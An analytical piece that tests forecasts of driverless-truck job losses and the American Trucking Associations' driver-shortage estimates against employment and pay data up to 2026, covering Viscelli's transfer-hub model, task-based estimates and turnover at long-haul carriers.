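| Forecast | Claim | Date | What had to happen first | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times headline | Robots could replace 1.7 million truckers | September 2026 | Nothing stated | Due and missed |
| International Transport Forum, Disruptive | 3.4–4.4 million jobs redundant in the US and Europe | 2030 | Driverless trucks on half of long-distance routes from 2021 | Not yet due, but the condition failed |
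| International Transport Forum, Regulated | The same range | 2030 | Driverless trucks on all long-distance routes from 2028 | Not yet due |
| Goldman Sachs | 300,000 driving jobs lost a year at the peak | About 2042 | Slow, steady adoption | Not yet due |
| White House | 2.2–3.1 million jobs threatened or altered | None | Widespread adoption | Undated |
| Center for Global Policy Solutions | More than 4 million jobs lost | None | A rapid transition | Undated, and no rapid transition so far |

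Only the headline was clearly wrong. Strictly speaking, the Forum's Disruptive scenario was never tested, because carriers did not adopt the trucks. Its calculation of what fast adoption would do to jobs has therefore not been disproved, but the lack of adoption counts against its judgment that adoption could begin in 2021.

### What it would take to lose half the jobs by 2030

The Regulated scenario still has four years to run, so we can work out how fast jobs would have to disappear from now on. The best starting figure for the United States is the 2,235,100 heavy truck drivers, including the self-employed, whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted for 2024. The Forum's figure of 2.4 million for 2015 comes from a different method, so the difference is not evidence of lost jobs. For Europe, the starting figure is the Forum's 3.2 million, which is eleven years old, though the Forum expected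 the distance European trucks travel to stay about the same.

| | Drivers | Jobs to lose by the end of 2030 | Jobs to lose each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.24 million | 1.1–1.6 million | 280,000–390,000 |
| Europe | 3.2 million | 1.6–2.2 million | 400,000–560,000 |
| Both | 5.4 million | 2.7–3.8 million | 680,000–950,000 |

Employment would have to shrink by 16 to 26 percent every year in both places. If "by 2030" means the start of that year, only three years remain and the required rates rise to 21 to 33 percent. American employers cut 185,000 heavy truck driving jobs in the four years after May 2007, or about 46,000 a year, during the occupation's worst slump this century. Even the low American figure, a loss of 280,000 jobs a year for heavy trucks alone, is close to the peak annual loss Goldman Sachs expected around 2042 for truck, bus and taxi drivers combined.

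Carriers could not reach even the low figure just by not replacing drivers who leave. Going by the bureau's projected openings, about 229,000 American heavy truck drivers a year retire or move to other work. A nationwide hiring freeze would fall short even in its first year, and by more each year after that as the workforce shrank.

The gap is wider in Europe. The Forum projected that the number of male drivers aged 45 or older in 2015 would fall by about 970,000 over the next decade, mostly through retirement. That is under 100,000 a year, while Europe would now have to lose 400,000 or more each year to match the forecast job losses. Some younger drivers leave too, but the Forum's data show only the net change in each age group, and more young men were joining than leaving.

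The driverless trucks needed for the forecast job losses have not been built. If each did the work of two drivers, carriers would need 560,000 to 780,000 trucks in the United States alone by the end of 2030. Paxton expects Aurora's contractor to build about 1,000 in 2027.

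## Estimates built from tasks and types of haul

Most forecasts from 2016 and 2017 started from the total number of truck drivers. Over the next few years, a handful of researchers started instead from the freight, asking which trips a truck that can drive itself only on highways could take over and who would do the rest of the work. Most of them estimated that between 200,000 and 450,000 American jobs were at risk, a fraction of the earlier totals. They were also vaguer about dates, so their estimates are harder to check against the employment record.

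### How a transfer hub would work

The most detailed of these studies is Viscelli's *Driverless?* (2018). Steve Viscelli, a University of Pennsylvania sociologist who had driven trucks for an earlier book, interviewed engineers, truck makers, carriers, drivers and union officials. Most thought reliable self-driving on local streets was decades away but that highway self-driving might come much sooner.

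A carrier can get around that gap by changing trucks partway. A local driver takes a loaded trailer from a factory or warehouse to a lot beside an interstate exit on the edge of the city. A driverless tractor then hauls the trailer to a similar lot near its destination, where another local driver picks it up and delivers it. Viscelli called these lots "autonomous truck ports", though most other writers call them transfer hubs.

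The extra handling takes time and money, so the driverless highway miles have to save enough to cover it. *Optimizing Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks* (2023) tested this in a simulation using 6,842 loads hauled for Ryder, a truck-leasing and logistics company. Assuming that a driverless mile cost 25 to 40 percent less than an ordinary one, the whole system, including the human-driven miles at each end, cost 20 to 37 percent less to run. The savings levelled off at about 100 driverless trucks, because each could work around the clock.

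Viscelli considered five other arrangements, which put widely different numbers of jobs at risk. In one, which the American Trucking Associations favored, a driver sleeps in the back while the truck drives itself on the highway, so every truck keeps a driver. In another, remote pilots steer the truck through city streets and dock workers do everything else, which he thought could eliminate perhaps 90 percent of a long-haul driver's working time. He judged the transfer hub the most likely, with some trucks later running directly between warehouses near an interstate.

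A labor research center at the University of California, Berkeley, and a community organizing group commissioned Viscelli's study. He had also consulted for Uber's self-driving truck unit, so he had ties to both sides of the argument.

### From 2.1 million drivers to 294,000

Viscelli started with about 2.1 million heavy truck drivers, including the self-employed. For each segment of the industry, he asked how much uninterrupted highway driving the drivers did, how much other work they did, whether the customers had large warehouses, and whether the carriers were big enough to buy and run the new trucks.

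The two groups that stood out were truckload drivers who haul ordinary box trailers ("dry vans") or refrigerated ones for large for-hire carriers, and linehaul drivers, who move trailers between the terminals of less-than-truckload and parcel companies. He thought flatbeds, tankers and local deliveries would be hard to automate. He thought the same of most companies' own fleets, because their drivers often travel through cities and unload at stores.

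No government survey counts drivers in these segments, so Viscelli estimated their number from revenue. The 86 largest dry van carriers took in about $30.5 billion from dry van freight. Five carriers that hauled almost nothing else had revenue of $1.5 billion and 8,619 drivers, or about $174,000 per driver. Dividing $30.5 billion by $174,000 gives about 175,000 drivers.

| Segment | Revenue of large carriers | Revenue per driver | Drivers at risk |
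|---|---|---|---|
| Dry van truckload | $30.5 billion | $174,000 | 175,000 |
| Refrigerated truckload | $7.6 billion | $209,000 | 36,000 |
| Less-than-truckload linehaul | $33.7 billion | $266,000 | 51,000 |
| Parcel linehaul | – | – | 32,000 |
| Total | | | 294,000 |

Less-than-truckload revenue implies 127,000 drivers, and Viscelli assumed that 40 percent did linehaul work. For parcels, he took the number of tractors UPS and FedEx owned and subtracted those he thought they used for less-than-truckload freight.

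Some of these steps are shaky. Viscelli left out the dry van carrier Heartland Express because its reported revenue per driver looked implausibly low. Including it raises the dry van figure from 175,000 to about 200,000. People in the industry told him the linehaul share was anywhere from 20 to 45 percent, and at 25 percent his estimate of 51,000 linehaul drivers falls to about 32,000. Errors of this size don't matter much compared with the 2.1 million figure that his estimate replaces.

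Viscelli wrote that automation could replace "as many as 294,000" long-distance drivers, but he counted only those at large companies. He also expected smaller carriers to cut wages, sell up or go out of business once they had to compete with driverless trucks, so total job losses could exceed 294,000.

Gittleman and Monaco reached a higher figure with a simpler method in *Automation Isn't About to Make Truckers Obsolete*, a summary of their research for general readers. They assumed that Level 4 trucks would work mainly on long highway trips. In a federal survey of truck use, they found that roughly a quarter of heavy trucks ran hauls of 201 miles or more. They applied that share to the country's heavy truck drivers and got about 450,000 people. Later researchers have cited 400,000 as the upper bound in the published paper.

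That survey dated from 2002 and counted trucks rather than drivers. A long-haul truck probably keeps a driver busy all week, while some local trucks sit idle for days, so the long-haul share of drivers may be higher than a quarter. Gittleman and Monaco's figure also includes small carriers and every kind of trailer, which would explain much of the difference from Viscelli's. The two estimates, one based on company revenue and the other on truck use, differ by less than a factor of two. That is decent evidence that hundreds of thousands of drivers are in the group most exposed to highway automation.

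### Weather, roads and the share of driving hours

In 2022 Aniruddh Mohan and Parth Vaishnav asked how much long-haul work a driverless truck could do if it could not go everywhere. They started with the 2017 Commodity Flow Survey, in which about 60,000 businesses reported samples of their shipments, and kept the nearly 1.5 million truck shipments that travelled more than 150 miles. They looked up the routes on Google Maps and counted stretches averaging at least 50 miles per hour as highway. Then they calculated how many hours a driver would need for each part of each trip under the 11-hour daily limit, and scaled up the sample to represent all such shipments.

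| Where driverless trucks could run | Share of long-haul hours affected |
|---|---|
| Only within and between southern, sunny states | 10% |
| Also in every state from April to September | More than half |
| Also on all trips over 500 miles | A further 33 points |
| On all highways, all year | 94% |

Each row includes the ones above it. Headlines cited the 94 percent figure, but companies were testing under the conditions in the first row. Fortune (2022) reported that self-driving trucks were still mostly limited to the Sun Belt because they did badly in heavy snow and fog. Vaishnav told his employer, the University of Michigan, that the effects "may not happen all at once".

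Mohan and Vaishnav did not convert the hours into jobs, because nobody knows how many long-haul drivers there are. Estimates ran from about 300,000 to 550,000. Applying their range of shares to that range of drivers gives between 30,000 and more than 500,000 jobs. The scenario in the bottom row of the table affects nine times as many hours as the one in the top row, so the weather a truck can handle matters more than the disagreement over the number of drivers.

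Driverless trucks still carry freight on only a few public highway routes in and around Texas, well short of even the first row of the table. If carriers automated every long-haul highway trip in the Sun Belt, they would affect the work of 30,000 to 55,000 drivers, or 1.5 to 2.7 percent of all heavy truck drivers. A change of that size would be only just large enough to distinguish from sampling error in the OEWS count.

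The hours in these estimates include the ten-hour rests that the law requires on longer trips, but leave out the time drivers spend loading, waiting and doing paperwork. This omission matters for what happens to local jobs.

### Would local jobs replace the long-haul ones?

Each load that passes through a transfer hub needs a local driver at both ends, so hubs would create local jobs while eliminating long-haul ones. Developers of driverless trucks like this argument because they can use it to respond to concerns about job losses. Alden Woodrow, chief executive of the startup Ike, said people at barbecues kept asking him whether he was putting truck drivers out of work.

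In late 2019 Ike published a model it had built with the Yale economist Charles Hodgson. FreightWaves' *Fear not the robo-apocalpyse, analysis of autonomous trucking suggests* described the method. Hodgson assumed that driverless trucks would do only highway driving and that people would drive an average of 25 miles at each end of a trip. He projected the number of miles of each kind, including those from the extra freight that lower prices would attract, and divided by the miles a trucker drives in a year.

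According to Clevenger's *Self-Driving Trucks and Presidential Politics*, the model projected that driverless trucks would replace about 210,000 long-haul jobs by 2030 and create 136,000 short-haul ones, a net loss of 74,000. Hodgson expected 78,000 long-haul drivers to retire over the same decade, so in theory no layoffs would be needed.

The calculation works only if tens of thousands of long-haul drivers are willing to become local drivers. Ike had a commercial interest in saying that they would be, and Woodrow acknowledged that the results depended on his company's approach. "If you change the assumptions, you change the answers," he told FreightWaves. To its credit, Ike put the code and data online, so anyone could test other assumptions. Developers still make the general argument. *Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025), from the Daimler-controlled company Torc, forecast growing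 demand for drivers and more than 240,000 available jobs a year, most of which would only replace people who leave.

Mohan and Vaishnav reached nearly the opposite conclusion about local jobs. They calculated that even if cheaper trucking increased demand by half, the share of long-haul hours lost would fall only from 94 to 89 percent, because city driving is such a small part of a long trip that increasing it by half adds few hours.

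They disagree with Ike partly because they measured different things. Viscelli cited a large carrier's estimate that driving takes only about half the working time in many long-haul jobs. Suppose a driver works 60 hours a week and drives for 30 of them, 94 percent of that on highways. A driverless truck would take over about 28 hours, leaving two hours of local driving and 30 of loading, inspecting, coupling, paperwork and a lot of waiting. In a transfer-hub system, most of those 30 hours would pass to the local drivers at either end.

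Up to 53 percent of long-haul hours could survive as local work, even though only 6 percent of the driving does. Ike's ratio of 65 local jobs for every 100 long-haul ones, which includes extra freight, isn't absurd. But drivers paid by the mile earn little or nothing for waiting, so a local driver could end up with half the hours of the old job and much less than half the pay.

Economists studying this for the Department of Transportation also expected displaced drivers to find local work. They modelled the whole US economy with slow, medium and fast adoption, and employment at for-hire trucking firms fell by 20 to 25 percent in all three cases. They found layoffs only with fast adoption, in which 75 percent of new truck purchases would be self-driving within ten years of the technology's arrival. FreightWaves' *DOT study predicts no mass layoffs from driverless trucks* put those layoffs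 at no more than 1.7 percent of long-haul drivers in any year, over five years. *Evaluating the impact of automation in long-haul trucking using USAGE-Hwy* (Taylor and Waschik, 2022) gives a maximum of about 10,000 drivers laid off in a year. Roughly a tenth of workers leave the occupation every year anyway.

Even if there are few layoffs, the new jobs may be far from where many truckers live. About 40 percent of older truckers come from rural areas, while the hubs would be near cities. Mohan and Vaishnav interviewed only five drivers, but nearly all of them said they would find shorter trips and lower pay unattractive.

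### Which jobs would go

Viscelli was less worried about the number of jobs than about their quality. He thought local trucking and delivery might add more jobs than automation removed, partly because of online shopping, but that most of the new jobs would be bad ones unless governments stepped in.

| Type of work | Average yearly pay in Viscelli's sources | What he expected |
|---|---|---|
| Less-than-truckload linehaul | $69,208 | Significant job loss |
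| Parcel linehaul | $59,660 | Significant job loss |
| Large truckload carriers | $46,641–$53,690 | Significant job loss |
| Local pickup and delivery | $35,610 | Strong growth |
| Port driving, as an employee | $35,000 | The likely model for hub work |
| Port driving, as a contractor | $28,783 | The likely model for hub work |

The first two rows cover the 83,000 good jobs. Many of these drivers belong to unions and stay until they retire. The third row covers the 211,000 truckload jobs, where turnover at the large carriers was close to 100 percent a year. Viscelli described these as hard jobs that still paid better than most work open to people with only a high school education.

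He predicted that hub driving would resemble port driving because the economics are similar. The trips are short, so an old, cheap truck will do, and almost anyone can enter the business. Shippers and carriers can then make the many small operators bear the cost of waiting. Surveys of more than 2,000 port drivers found that over 80 percent worked as contractors and that drivers averaged 59 hours a week.

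The comparison with ports may be too gloomy. Hub work might go to the large carriers that own the driverless trucks and already employ local drivers. In pay data Viscelli presented, pickup and delivery drivers at less-than-truckload companies earned only about $9,600 a year less than linehaul drivers. Local driving pays badly in some parts of the industry and reasonably well in others, and which part the hubs would resemble depends on who runs them. Viscelli similarly argued that labor rules would decide the quality of the new jobs.

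### The work that is not driving

Gittleman and Monaco, among others, also argued that mass job losses were unlikely because truck drivers do more than drive. Brookings, a Washington think tank, had made the same case using the O*NET database, noting that drivers inspect freight, fix equipment and make deliveries. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn had made a similar objection to Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

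Gittleman and Monaco had better data than most, from a federal survey of job requirements. In that survey, more than 80 percent of tractor-trailer driving jobs needed at least medium strength, and 42 percent needed heavy strength, mainly for loading and unloading. The two pointed out that nobody was widely testing machines to do that work. Sensors can detect a low tire or a shifting load, but a person still has to fix the problem. Land Line also reported their questions about breakdowns and theft, such as who would protect the cargo when a driverless truck stopped on the roadside.

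A serious objection to this argument is that many of these tasks fall to the driver only because the driver is there. Without a driver, a carrier can drop some of them, such as logging the driver's hours, and give the others to somebody else. Warehouse workers can load the trailer, as they already do at many large facilities, and a repair crew can come out to a breakdown.

Long-haul drivers interviewed by Mohan and Vaishnav gave the objection some support. They said that when a truck broke down, they usually called the company, which sent a mechanic or booked a repair. None saw a major barrier to driverless trucks on highways in good conditions. Some union contracts limit drivers to driving. The strength figures also cover all heavy truck drivers, including those who deliver building materials and unload at each stop, so they overstate how much lifting a typical long-haul driver does.

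The first driverless runs also support it. Setting out warning triangles behind a stopped truck seemed to need a human until Aurora got a waiver to use flashing lights on the cab instead. Trucks now carry freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody aboard, so a carrier can evidently do without a long-haul driver's other work between terminals on a 240-mile trip.

The reply is that people would still have to do most of the remaining work, such as coupling trailers, inspecting and fueling tractors, and dealing with customers. Transfer hubs would add work because each load would change tractors twice. *Driverless?* describes hub staff who would inspect and fuel the trucks, and *Autonomous Trucking*, a University of California white paper, concluded that people would have lasting roles before the trip, on the road and at remote control centers.

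Both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different totals. If a hub technician takes over a driver's inspections, the work remains but the number of truck drivers falls. Non-driving tasks therefore protect a driver's job only where one person has to do both kinds of work on the same trip. This applies to drivers who deliver heating oil or concrete, but much less to those who haul sealed trailers between warehouses. The argument that non-driving tasks protect jobs is thus a strong objection to forecasts that counted all 1.7 million heavy truck drivers, but it does little to show that the few hundred thousand long-haul jobs that were left are safe.

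### What the record can test so far

Viscelli gave the most detailed timetable, and he called it the most aggressive that anyone could realistically envision. He also wrote that significant effects on jobs were unlikely before about 2028. The years in this table count from September 2018, when he published the timetable.

| Viscelli's stage | Driverless trucking he envisioned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
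| 2018–2021 | Pilot programs, perhaps some with no driver | Mostly tests with safety drivers, and a few short driverless runs |
| 2021–2025 | A few fleets running between hubs in the Southwest | Aurora began driverless runs in Texas in spring 2025 |
| 2025–2028 | Several thousand autonomous trucks | Aurora had 25 trucks operating in late July 2026 |
| 2028–2033 | Spread to main freight routes nationwide | Not yet due |
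| 2033–2043 | Replacement of most dry van and refrigerated long-haul | Not yet due |

Deployment roughly matched the first two stages of his timetable but has fallen well behind the third. He meant the timetable as the fastest plausible case, so the delay does not show he was wrong, and his warning not to expect job losses within a decade has held up for eight years. Gittleman and Monaco were also right that millions of jobs would not disappear soon, but so few automated trucks are on the road that the reasons they gave have hardly mattered yet.

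Ike's predicted dates have proved less accurate. Transport Topics' *Ike Maintains Automation Will Add Truck Driving Jobs* described a launch in Texas in 2024, expansion through the Southwest and into California in 2026, and trucks across the continent by 2028. Clevenger gave 2023 for the launch. Automated trucks did launch in Texas only a year or two late, but California was still issuing its first permits to test heavy ones in August 2026. None of the trucks launched were Ike's. VentureBeat noted that Ike's trucks had safety drivers during tests in 2019, and Heavy Duty Trucking's *Autonomous Truck Developer Ike Acquired by Nuro* (2020) reported its sale to a company that makes small delivery vehicles. The forecasts of 210,000 lost jobs and 136,000 new ones are for 2030, but neither looks possible now.

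The number of light truck drivers, the group whose pay Viscelli used for local delivery, rose about 12 percent, from 877,670 in his 2017 data to 983,300 in May 2025. He was right that this work would grow, but he expected driverless trucks to cause part of the growth, and they can have caused hardly any of it.

His warning about pay is harder to check. Average pay for light and heavy truck drivers has risen at about the same rate since 2013, which gives no sign that local work is getting worse. But Viscelli was most worried about companies replacing employees with contractors, whom OEWS does not count. If that happened, the worst-paid drivers would drop out of the statistics, and the average for the remaining drivers could rise.

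It is also too early to test whether automation would destroy the best jobs. For-hire firms have cut some heavy truck drivers since 2023, but because of a freight slump. The largest employer in Viscelli's less-than-truckload sample, with 19,522 drivers, was YRC Worldwide, which was renamed Yellow and closed in 2023 after running out of money. At his 40 percent linehaul share, about 7,800 of those drivers would have held the good jobs he thought were at risk. Any later comparison of his estimate of 83,000 such jobs with the number of linehaul drivers left will have to avoid attributing losses like these to automation.

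Viscelli pointed out another weakness in such estimates, including his own: they assume that freight networks would stay the same after trucks became automated. He called this the "Jetsons fallacy", after the 1960s cartoon that gave futuristic gadgets to an otherwise unchanged American family. Walmart, for example, placed its distribution centers so that a driver could reach the stores and return within a day. Trucks that don't have to stop for a driver to sleep could serve stores twice as far away, and Walmart might then close some centers, which would change the length and number of trips. The estimates of 294,000 jobs, 450,000 jobs and 94 percent of hours are all based on a freight network shaped partly by how far human drivers can travel in a working day.

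## Forecasts of a driver shortage

While banks and journalists were forecasting job losses in trucking, the American Trucking Associations was forecasting a shortage of drivers. In October 2015 it estimated that the industry lacked 38,000 drivers and warned that the gap could reach 174,500 by 2024. In 2024 its chief economist gave no exact figure and said the shortage had eased because freight was weak. Economists who tested the claim concluded that the market for truck drivers works much like the market for other manual workers. They made an exception for long-haul truckload carriers, which lose drivers at a very high rate.

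### Nine years away in every edition

Carriers were complaining of a shortage by the late 1980s, and the American Trucking Associations dates the first count, roughly 20,000 drivers, to a 2005 report. Bob Costello, its chief economist, has presented the estimates since 2015. The table's 2015 figures come from *Truck Driver Shortage Analysis 2015* (Costello and Suarez, 2015), the 2017 figures from *New Report Says National Shortage of Truck Drivers to Reach 50,000* (American Trucking Associations, 2017), the 2019 figures from *Truck Driver Shortage Analysis 2019* (Costello and Karickhoff, 2019), and the 2021 figures from *Driver Shortage Update 2021* (American Trucking Associations, 2021). FleetOwner and CCJ's *Driver shortage number drops, still near record high* reported the 2022 figures, and Trucking Dive (2023) reported the last one.

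| Edition | Estimated shortage | Forecast for the next year or two | Long-range forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 38,000 in 2014 | 47,500 in 2015; 73,500 in 2016 | 174,500 by 2024 |
| October 2017 | 36,500 in 2016 | 50,000 in 2017 | More than 174,000 by 2026 |
| July 2019 | 60,800 in 2018 | 59,500 in 2019 | 160,000 by 2028 |
| October 2021 | Just over 80,000 in 2021 | – | More than 160,000 by 2030 |
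| October 2022 | 78,000 in 2022 | 64,000 in 2023; more than 82,000 in 2024 | More than 160,000 by 2031 |
| October 2023 | 60,000 or less in 2023 | – | – |

Every long-range forecast is for a date nine years after its edition. Costello and his colleagues wrote that they meant the numbers as a warning of what could happen if the trend continued, not as a prediction of a shortage of that size.

*ATA's "Driver Shortage" Refuted By … ATA* (2023) compares the 2015 forecasts with later estimates from the American Trucking Associations (ATA). The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small truckers, published the article in Land Line.

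| Year | Forecast made in 2015 | The association's later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 73,500 | 36,500 |
| 2018 | about 120,000 | 60,800 |
| 2023 | about 160,000 | 60,000 or less |

The error in the 2016 forecast is understandable because the forecast assumed a slightly stronger economy, and freight slumped instead. The errors for 2018 and 2023 have no similar justification, since 2018 was a boom year and the forecast was still double the actual figure. Forecasts made only a few months ahead were much more accurate, but they had to predict only a small change.

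### How the association calculates the gap

Costello does not ask carriers how many drivers they need, because a survey could count the same shortage more than once. If a shipper offers the same load to two carriers, and each would have to hire ten drivers to haul it, the survey would count 20 missing drivers when the freight needs only ten.

The association instead estimates how many tractor-trailer drivers the country's freight requires, using tractor counts and projected growth. It estimates supply much as the International Transport Forum did, using the Census Bureau's projections of the labor force by age and sex. Written out, the steps amount to this:

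Shortage = D − (L₁ × s₁ + L₂ × s₂ + …)

D is the number of drivers the freight requires. Each L is the number of workers in one age and sex group, and each s is the share of that group who drive tractor-trailers. The association describes these steps but, as the owner-operators fairly complain, doesn't publish the equations or the shares, so nobody outside it can rerun the forecast.

Retirements enter through the L terms, as older groups with many drivers shrink, and through a separate forecast of how many people the industry will have to hire. Of the 890,000 hires forecast in 2015, 45 percent would replace retirees, 33 percent would fill new jobs, and about 22 percent would replace drivers who quit the industry early or were dismissed. By 2019 the forecast was 1.1 million hires, 54 percent of them to replace retirees. Neither calculation includes drivers' moves from one carrier to another.

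The formula does not include pay. Costello and Karickhoff held every share s constant, assuming that the industry would get no better at attracting young people or women. In the same document, they expected pay to keep rising as long as the shortage lasted. Higher pay is the obvious way to raise the shares and the main thing that would end the shortage, so the forecast depends on leaving it out.

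By the association's figures, a small increase in the miles each driver covers would have made up most of the shortage. Costello and Karickhoff gave the example of a driver who spends less time waiting at warehouses and so covers 9,000 miles a month instead of 8,500, an increase of 5.9 percent. The 2015 edition gives a figure of at most 800,000 tractors in long-distance use. A 5.9 percent gain for all of them would equal adding 47,000 trucks and drivers, more than three-quarters of the shortage estimated for 2018.

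### What Burks and Monaco tested

Economists define a shortage as employers wanting more workers at the going wage than are willing to work for it. Employers then raise pay, some people take the job, some freight stops being worth moving, and the gap closes. A shortage can last only if something stops pay from rising or people from entering the job. A commercial license takes weeks or a few months to get, compared with a decade or more of training for a surgeon, so a truck-driver shortage lasting almost forty years would need some unusual explanation.

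In 2019, Stephen Burks and Kristen Monaco, who later criticized the automation forecasts with Gittleman, looked for evidence of a driver shortage. They used nationally representative data on heavy truck drivers from 2003 to 2017 to compare the market for drivers with those for other manual jobs needing similar training. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, summarize two of their results in a 2024 committee chapter, *Driver Retention and Turnover in Long-Distance Trucking*.

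Drivers at for-hire trucking firms leave their occupation at about the same rate as American workers in general. About 82 percent of each group were still in the same occupation a year later.

People were more likely to become and remain truck drivers when the hours and earnings compared well with those in jobs that take similar training. Phares and Balthrop followed this up in 2022 by looking at the industries that drivers come from and go to, and found that truck drivers respond even more strongly to differences in pay than workers in comparable occupations do. The association's method assumes these responses are zero.

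At an annual departure rate of 18 percent, about 300,000 of the 1.68 million heavy truck drivers in 2015 left the occupation within a year, and at least as many people joined. The claimed shortage of 50,000 drivers would equal about two months' recruiting. The 18 percent rate is higher than the roughly 10 percent implied by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections, probably because it includes people who leave for a year and come back.

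Burks and Monaco's yearly data on the whole occupation cannot rule out a shortage that lasts several months or is confined to one kind of trucking. They treated long-distance truckload, which employs about one heavy truck driver in five, as a special case because its turnover has been far above normal for decades.

### Why long-haul carriers keep losing drivers

From 1996 to early 2023, annual turnover averaged 92.7 percent at large truckload carriers and 77.6 percent at small ones. It averaged 11.8 percent among drivers who run between terminals for less-than-truckload carriers, and 15 percent at companies that run their own trucks. All these employers hire people with the same license to drive similar trucks on the same highways, so a national driver shortage cannot explain the difference. Even in 2009 and 2010, when manual workers had few other job options, annual turnover at large truckload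 carriers was 39 percent.

The National Academies committee reviewed more than two dozen studies of why drivers leave. When carriers pay by the mile, a late load or a closed road reduces the driver's earnings, and drivers whose earnings vary more from week to week are more likely to quit. Drivers also usually earn little or nothing for hours spent waiting at a warehouse. Those who served one shipper for a long period left less often than those sent wherever the next load happened to be, even when the pay was the same. Better dispatchers also reduce turnover. Recruiting firms that work for truckload carriers list pay and time at home as the main reasons drivers leave, and new drivers are typically away for a week or two at a time.

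Many drivers also start at truckload carriers. Insurers often want drivers to have two or three years' experience, unless the carrier insures itself, and less-than-truckload carriers and private fleets often replace retiring drivers by recruiting from truckload companies. Truckload companies therefore train beginners and lose them to better jobs. Many use training contracts, which require recruits to repay the cost of the course if they leave before a set time, often a year. These contracts mostly delay departures rather than prevent them. New drivers quit at higher rates than experienced ones, at least once they have stayed long enough to owe nothing for their training.

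A carrier could pay drivers enough to stay, but this may cost more than replacing them. In a hypothetical example, a carrier has 1,000 drivers, and each departure costs it $8,000 in recruiting, training and idle equipment. At 90 percent turnover, departures cost $7.2 million a year. At 15 percent, they would cost $1.2 million, a saving of $6 million. But if drivers want an extra $10,000 a year each to put up with the weeks away, the raises would cost $10 million, $4 million more than they save.

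The carrier also can't easily charge customers for the difference. The committee described the long-distance truckload market as close to perfect competition. Anyone who can lease a tractor can enter, shippers auction loads to the lowest bidder, and tens of thousands of small carriers survive alongside a few dozen very large ones. A carrier could instead plan routes that bring drivers home more often, but it would then turn down some loads and run more empty miles.

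High turnover also makes a carrier feel short of drivers even when there is no national shortage. If a carrier with 1,000 trucks had 927 driver departures a year and took three weeks to fill each empty seat, about 53 of its trucks would be idle on an average day. At the same rate, the roughly 500,000 long-haul drivers that Fortune (2018) counted would imply about 27,000 empty seats, around half the shortage of nearly 51,000 given in the same article. The committee called claims of a long-term shortage "spurious".

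### The industry's replies

Costello has long argued that the problem is worse than his numbers because many applicants are unqualified. He supported this with a survey result that seems to have changed between editions. In the 2015 edition, 88 percent of fleets surveyed in 2012 thought most applicants were not qualified. In the 2019 edition, 88 percent of fleets surveyed in 2015 were getting enough applicants, though many were not qualified. The later wording implies that plenty of people wanted the job. Carriers have good reasons to turn away someone with a bad driving record. But if carriers and their insurers set the standard, whether enough people meet it depends partly on what the job pays.

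Another reply is that drivers are old. The median long-haul driver was 49 in the 2015 edition and 46 in the 2019 edition, compared with 42 for all workers. Long-haul drivers were therefore getting younger in the years when retirements were supposed to widen the gap. Private fleets fit the association's argument better, since the median age of their drivers rose from 52 to 57, but they were also among the employers with the least trouble keeping drivers.

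By 2021 the association also attributed the shortage to the closure of driving schools during the pandemic and to failed drug tests, as more states legalized marijuana while federal rules still banned it for truckers. These were real obstacles to entry, though the school closures were temporary. The association also used the shortage figures to argue that Congress should let 18-year-olds drive trucks across state lines. Its members would gain from a larger supply of drivers. Owner-operators would lose from it, so their association also has an interest in its claim that there is no shortage and never was.

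In 2021 the association also argued that higher pay alone would not end the shortage because some drivers would use the extra money to work less, canceling out the benefit. That can happen, and Costello reported in 2022 that many drivers were doing so. But this effect is limited to existing drivers, and research by Burks and Monaco and by Phares and Balthrop suggests that raises also attract new ones. If a raise led existing drivers to cut their miles by 2 percent but attracted 5 percent more drivers, carriers would still have more capacity.

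Costello's best argument was that long-haul trucking had added no drivers in three years while local jobs kept growing, as Transport Topics' *Trucking Industry Now Short 80,000 Drivers* reported in 2021. "So this tells me this is all about lifestyle," he said. This fits the survey data, in which most of the growth in heavy truck drivers since 2015 took place outside the for-hire industry. It also fits what his critics say. If people with commercial licenses take local jobs instead of long-haul ones, the country has the drivers, and long-haul carriers are not offering enough to make up for the nights away. CCJ's *Economist says trucking short 80,000 drivers* (2021) reported that Costello conceded the idea of a shortage was relative and controversial.

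### What a chronic shortage should have done

A shortage that tripled in nine years should have made drivers' pay rise much faster than other workers' pay. Employment should have grown more slowly than freight required, and freight prices should have stayed high. Costello and Suarez also expected severe shipping delays and perhaps bare store shelves.

Median pay for heavy truck drivers rose about 8 percent after inflation between 2015 and 2025, and between 3 and 4 percent relative to the median employee's hourly pay. The number of heavy truck drivers grew about 9 percent more than total employment did. A small relative raise alongside a much larger relative increase in drivers is roughly what happens when employers want more workers and can get them. The comparison is crude, because part of the increase in drivers may come from changes in how the survey counts them.

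In 2015, Costello and Suarez forecast that growth would create nearly 300,000 driver jobs by 2024 while the shortage widened by 136,500, which implied that the supply of drivers would grow by about 160,000. The survey shows 384,000 more heavy truck drivers in May 2025 than in May 2015. That count is broader than theirs and may overstate the growth, but even half the increase would exceed the growth in supply their forecast implied.

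For-hire firms, where the forecast mattered most, added only 52,000 of those drivers, but the size of the forecast makes it hard to believe even for them. A shortage of 174,500 would be about a third of the long-haul workforce. With that many trucks idle, carriers could have charged shippers much more, yet they complained of low rates for nearly four years up to late 2025.

Sign-on bonuses followed a similar pattern. About half of truckload carriers offered one in 2014, and the median was $1,500. By 2017, when the estimated shortage had grown by a third, 44 percent offered one and the median was $2,000. Trade journals reported a $40,000 bonus for driving teams in 2018, but the typical bonus was worth about 3 percent of a year's pay.

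The pandemic boom looks more like a real shortage. According to Fortune, the association's own data put median long-haul pay at about $59,000 in the late 2010s, and CCJ reported average pay of about $70,000 for truckload drivers in 2021. A median and an average are not strictly comparable, but pay almost certainly rose faster than prices over those years, and deliveries were badly delayed. The market then adjusted, and trucking payrolls reached a record in October 2022, the month in which Costello estimated a shortage of 78,000 drivers and forecast a record shortage for 2024. Lockridge (2022), in *ATA*, reported his warning that payrolls leave out owner-operators, many of whom had recently been company drivers. The warning was fair, but those drivers were still hauling freight.

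By 2023 trucking firms were cutting tens of thousands of jobs and rates had fallen sharply, yet the association still estimated a shortage of up to 60,000 drivers. That estimate is hard to interpret, since there were too many trucks at the time. Trucking Dive (2024) quoted Costello as saying that things had improved "for all the wrong reasons", and he expected the shortage to return once freight picked up.

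### From numbers to quality, and the squeeze of 2026

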